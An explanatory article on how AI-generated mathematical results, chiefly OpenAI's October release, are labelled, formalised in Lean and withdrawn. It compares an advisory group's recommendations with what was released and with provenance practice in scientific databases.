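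The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of its members about setting up an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. Its nine members are unpaid. On 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians.

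They start with a distinction that most databases lack, between papers that some person fully understands and papers that nobody does. A mathematician who understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. For the rest, the group recommends a set of labels and records, which OpenAI followed only in part:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
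|---|---|
| A repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and recorded changes | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with recorded changes |
| A Lean proof where possible, and otherwise a clear statement of what has been formalised | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| The model, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and estimated cost for each result | Reasoning summaries for 10 of 372 families and an average computing time, but no prompts |
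| How the lab chose the problems, and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve | The number of problems attempted |

OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is still looking at community-hosted repositories and will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that the prompts and the computing times for individual problems are missing. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could see which kinds of problem the model usually gets wrong and read its claimed solutions to similar problems more carefully.

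The group also suggests machine-readable metadata to link the written text to the formal proof. Without such links, Bastounis and colleagues had to compare the paper with the Lean code themselves to find the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. If each lemma in a paper linked to its Lean version, or was marked as having none, a reader could make that comparison in minutes. The links would need checking too, since a model that writes a slightly different theorem may well link to it as though it were the same.

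AGMAI also asks for a file that lets Comparator check a proof against a trusted statement. Where formalising everything would take too long, a paper could be labelled as formalised except for certain standard results. This label is more useful than a yes or no because a specialist can concentrate on the part Lean has not checked.

Above all, the group asks AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It offers its other recommendations as advice for as long as the labs continue.

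News reports can add an unjustified label to a result. Engadget described OpenAI's results as "confirmed by" the advisory group, whose stated purpose is to advise companies on how to release results. The Free Press Journal reported that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's results.

Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard later in October want the community to take over more of this work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for connected, curated repositories of mathematics and for reusable formal libraries that experts in each subject help build and maintain. Experts are best placed to judge whether a definition has the intended meaning, but they also have the least time to do it.

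### Where labels disappear

| Collection | Origin | Confidence | Version | Withdrawal or correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Experiments only | Validation report | Version history for each entry | Obsolete entries stay available, with links to any replacement |
| AlphaFold Database | Predictions only | pLDDT and PAE | Number in the file name | No routine notice when an experiment contradicts a prediction |
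| Crystallography Open Database | Measured, with a separate theoretical collection | Measures of fit to the diffraction data | Public revision history | Flag on retracted entries |
| Materials Project | Note on whether the crystal has been observed | Energy above the hull, without an error bar | Database release | Marks outdated entries as deprecated |
| ClinVar | Named submitter | Stars for review, not probability | Number on each submission | Withdrawn or flagged submissions |
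| OpenAI's repository | An OpenAI model | Lean proof or none | Earlier versions kept | Notice explaining the gap |

An entry's origin, predicted or measured, is the easiest label to keep because a whole collection can share it. It is also the first label lost when someone merges two collections, because the merged version usually keeps only the fields that both have. For example, predicted and measured crystals both have atomic positions, but only the predicted ones come with an energy above the hull. The merged table keeps the positions and drops the energy, so nothing in it shows which positions were calculated.

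The simplest protection is to keep each entry's original identifier and version number through every merge. They take up little space, and a user can usually look up everything else from them. An AlphaFold file name contains the protein's UniProt identifier and the version of the prediction, so a biologist can trace the file years later if nobody has renamed it.

A withdrawal is harder to pass on because it happens after people have made copies. Anyone who downloaded OpenAI's repository on 6 October has all 722 manuscripts, including the three that OpenAI withdrew the next day. The withdrawal notices are only in the repository, so they will not see them unless they download it again or check each paper there before using it. If a developer trained a model on the first copy, deleting the three files would not remove what the model had learned from them.
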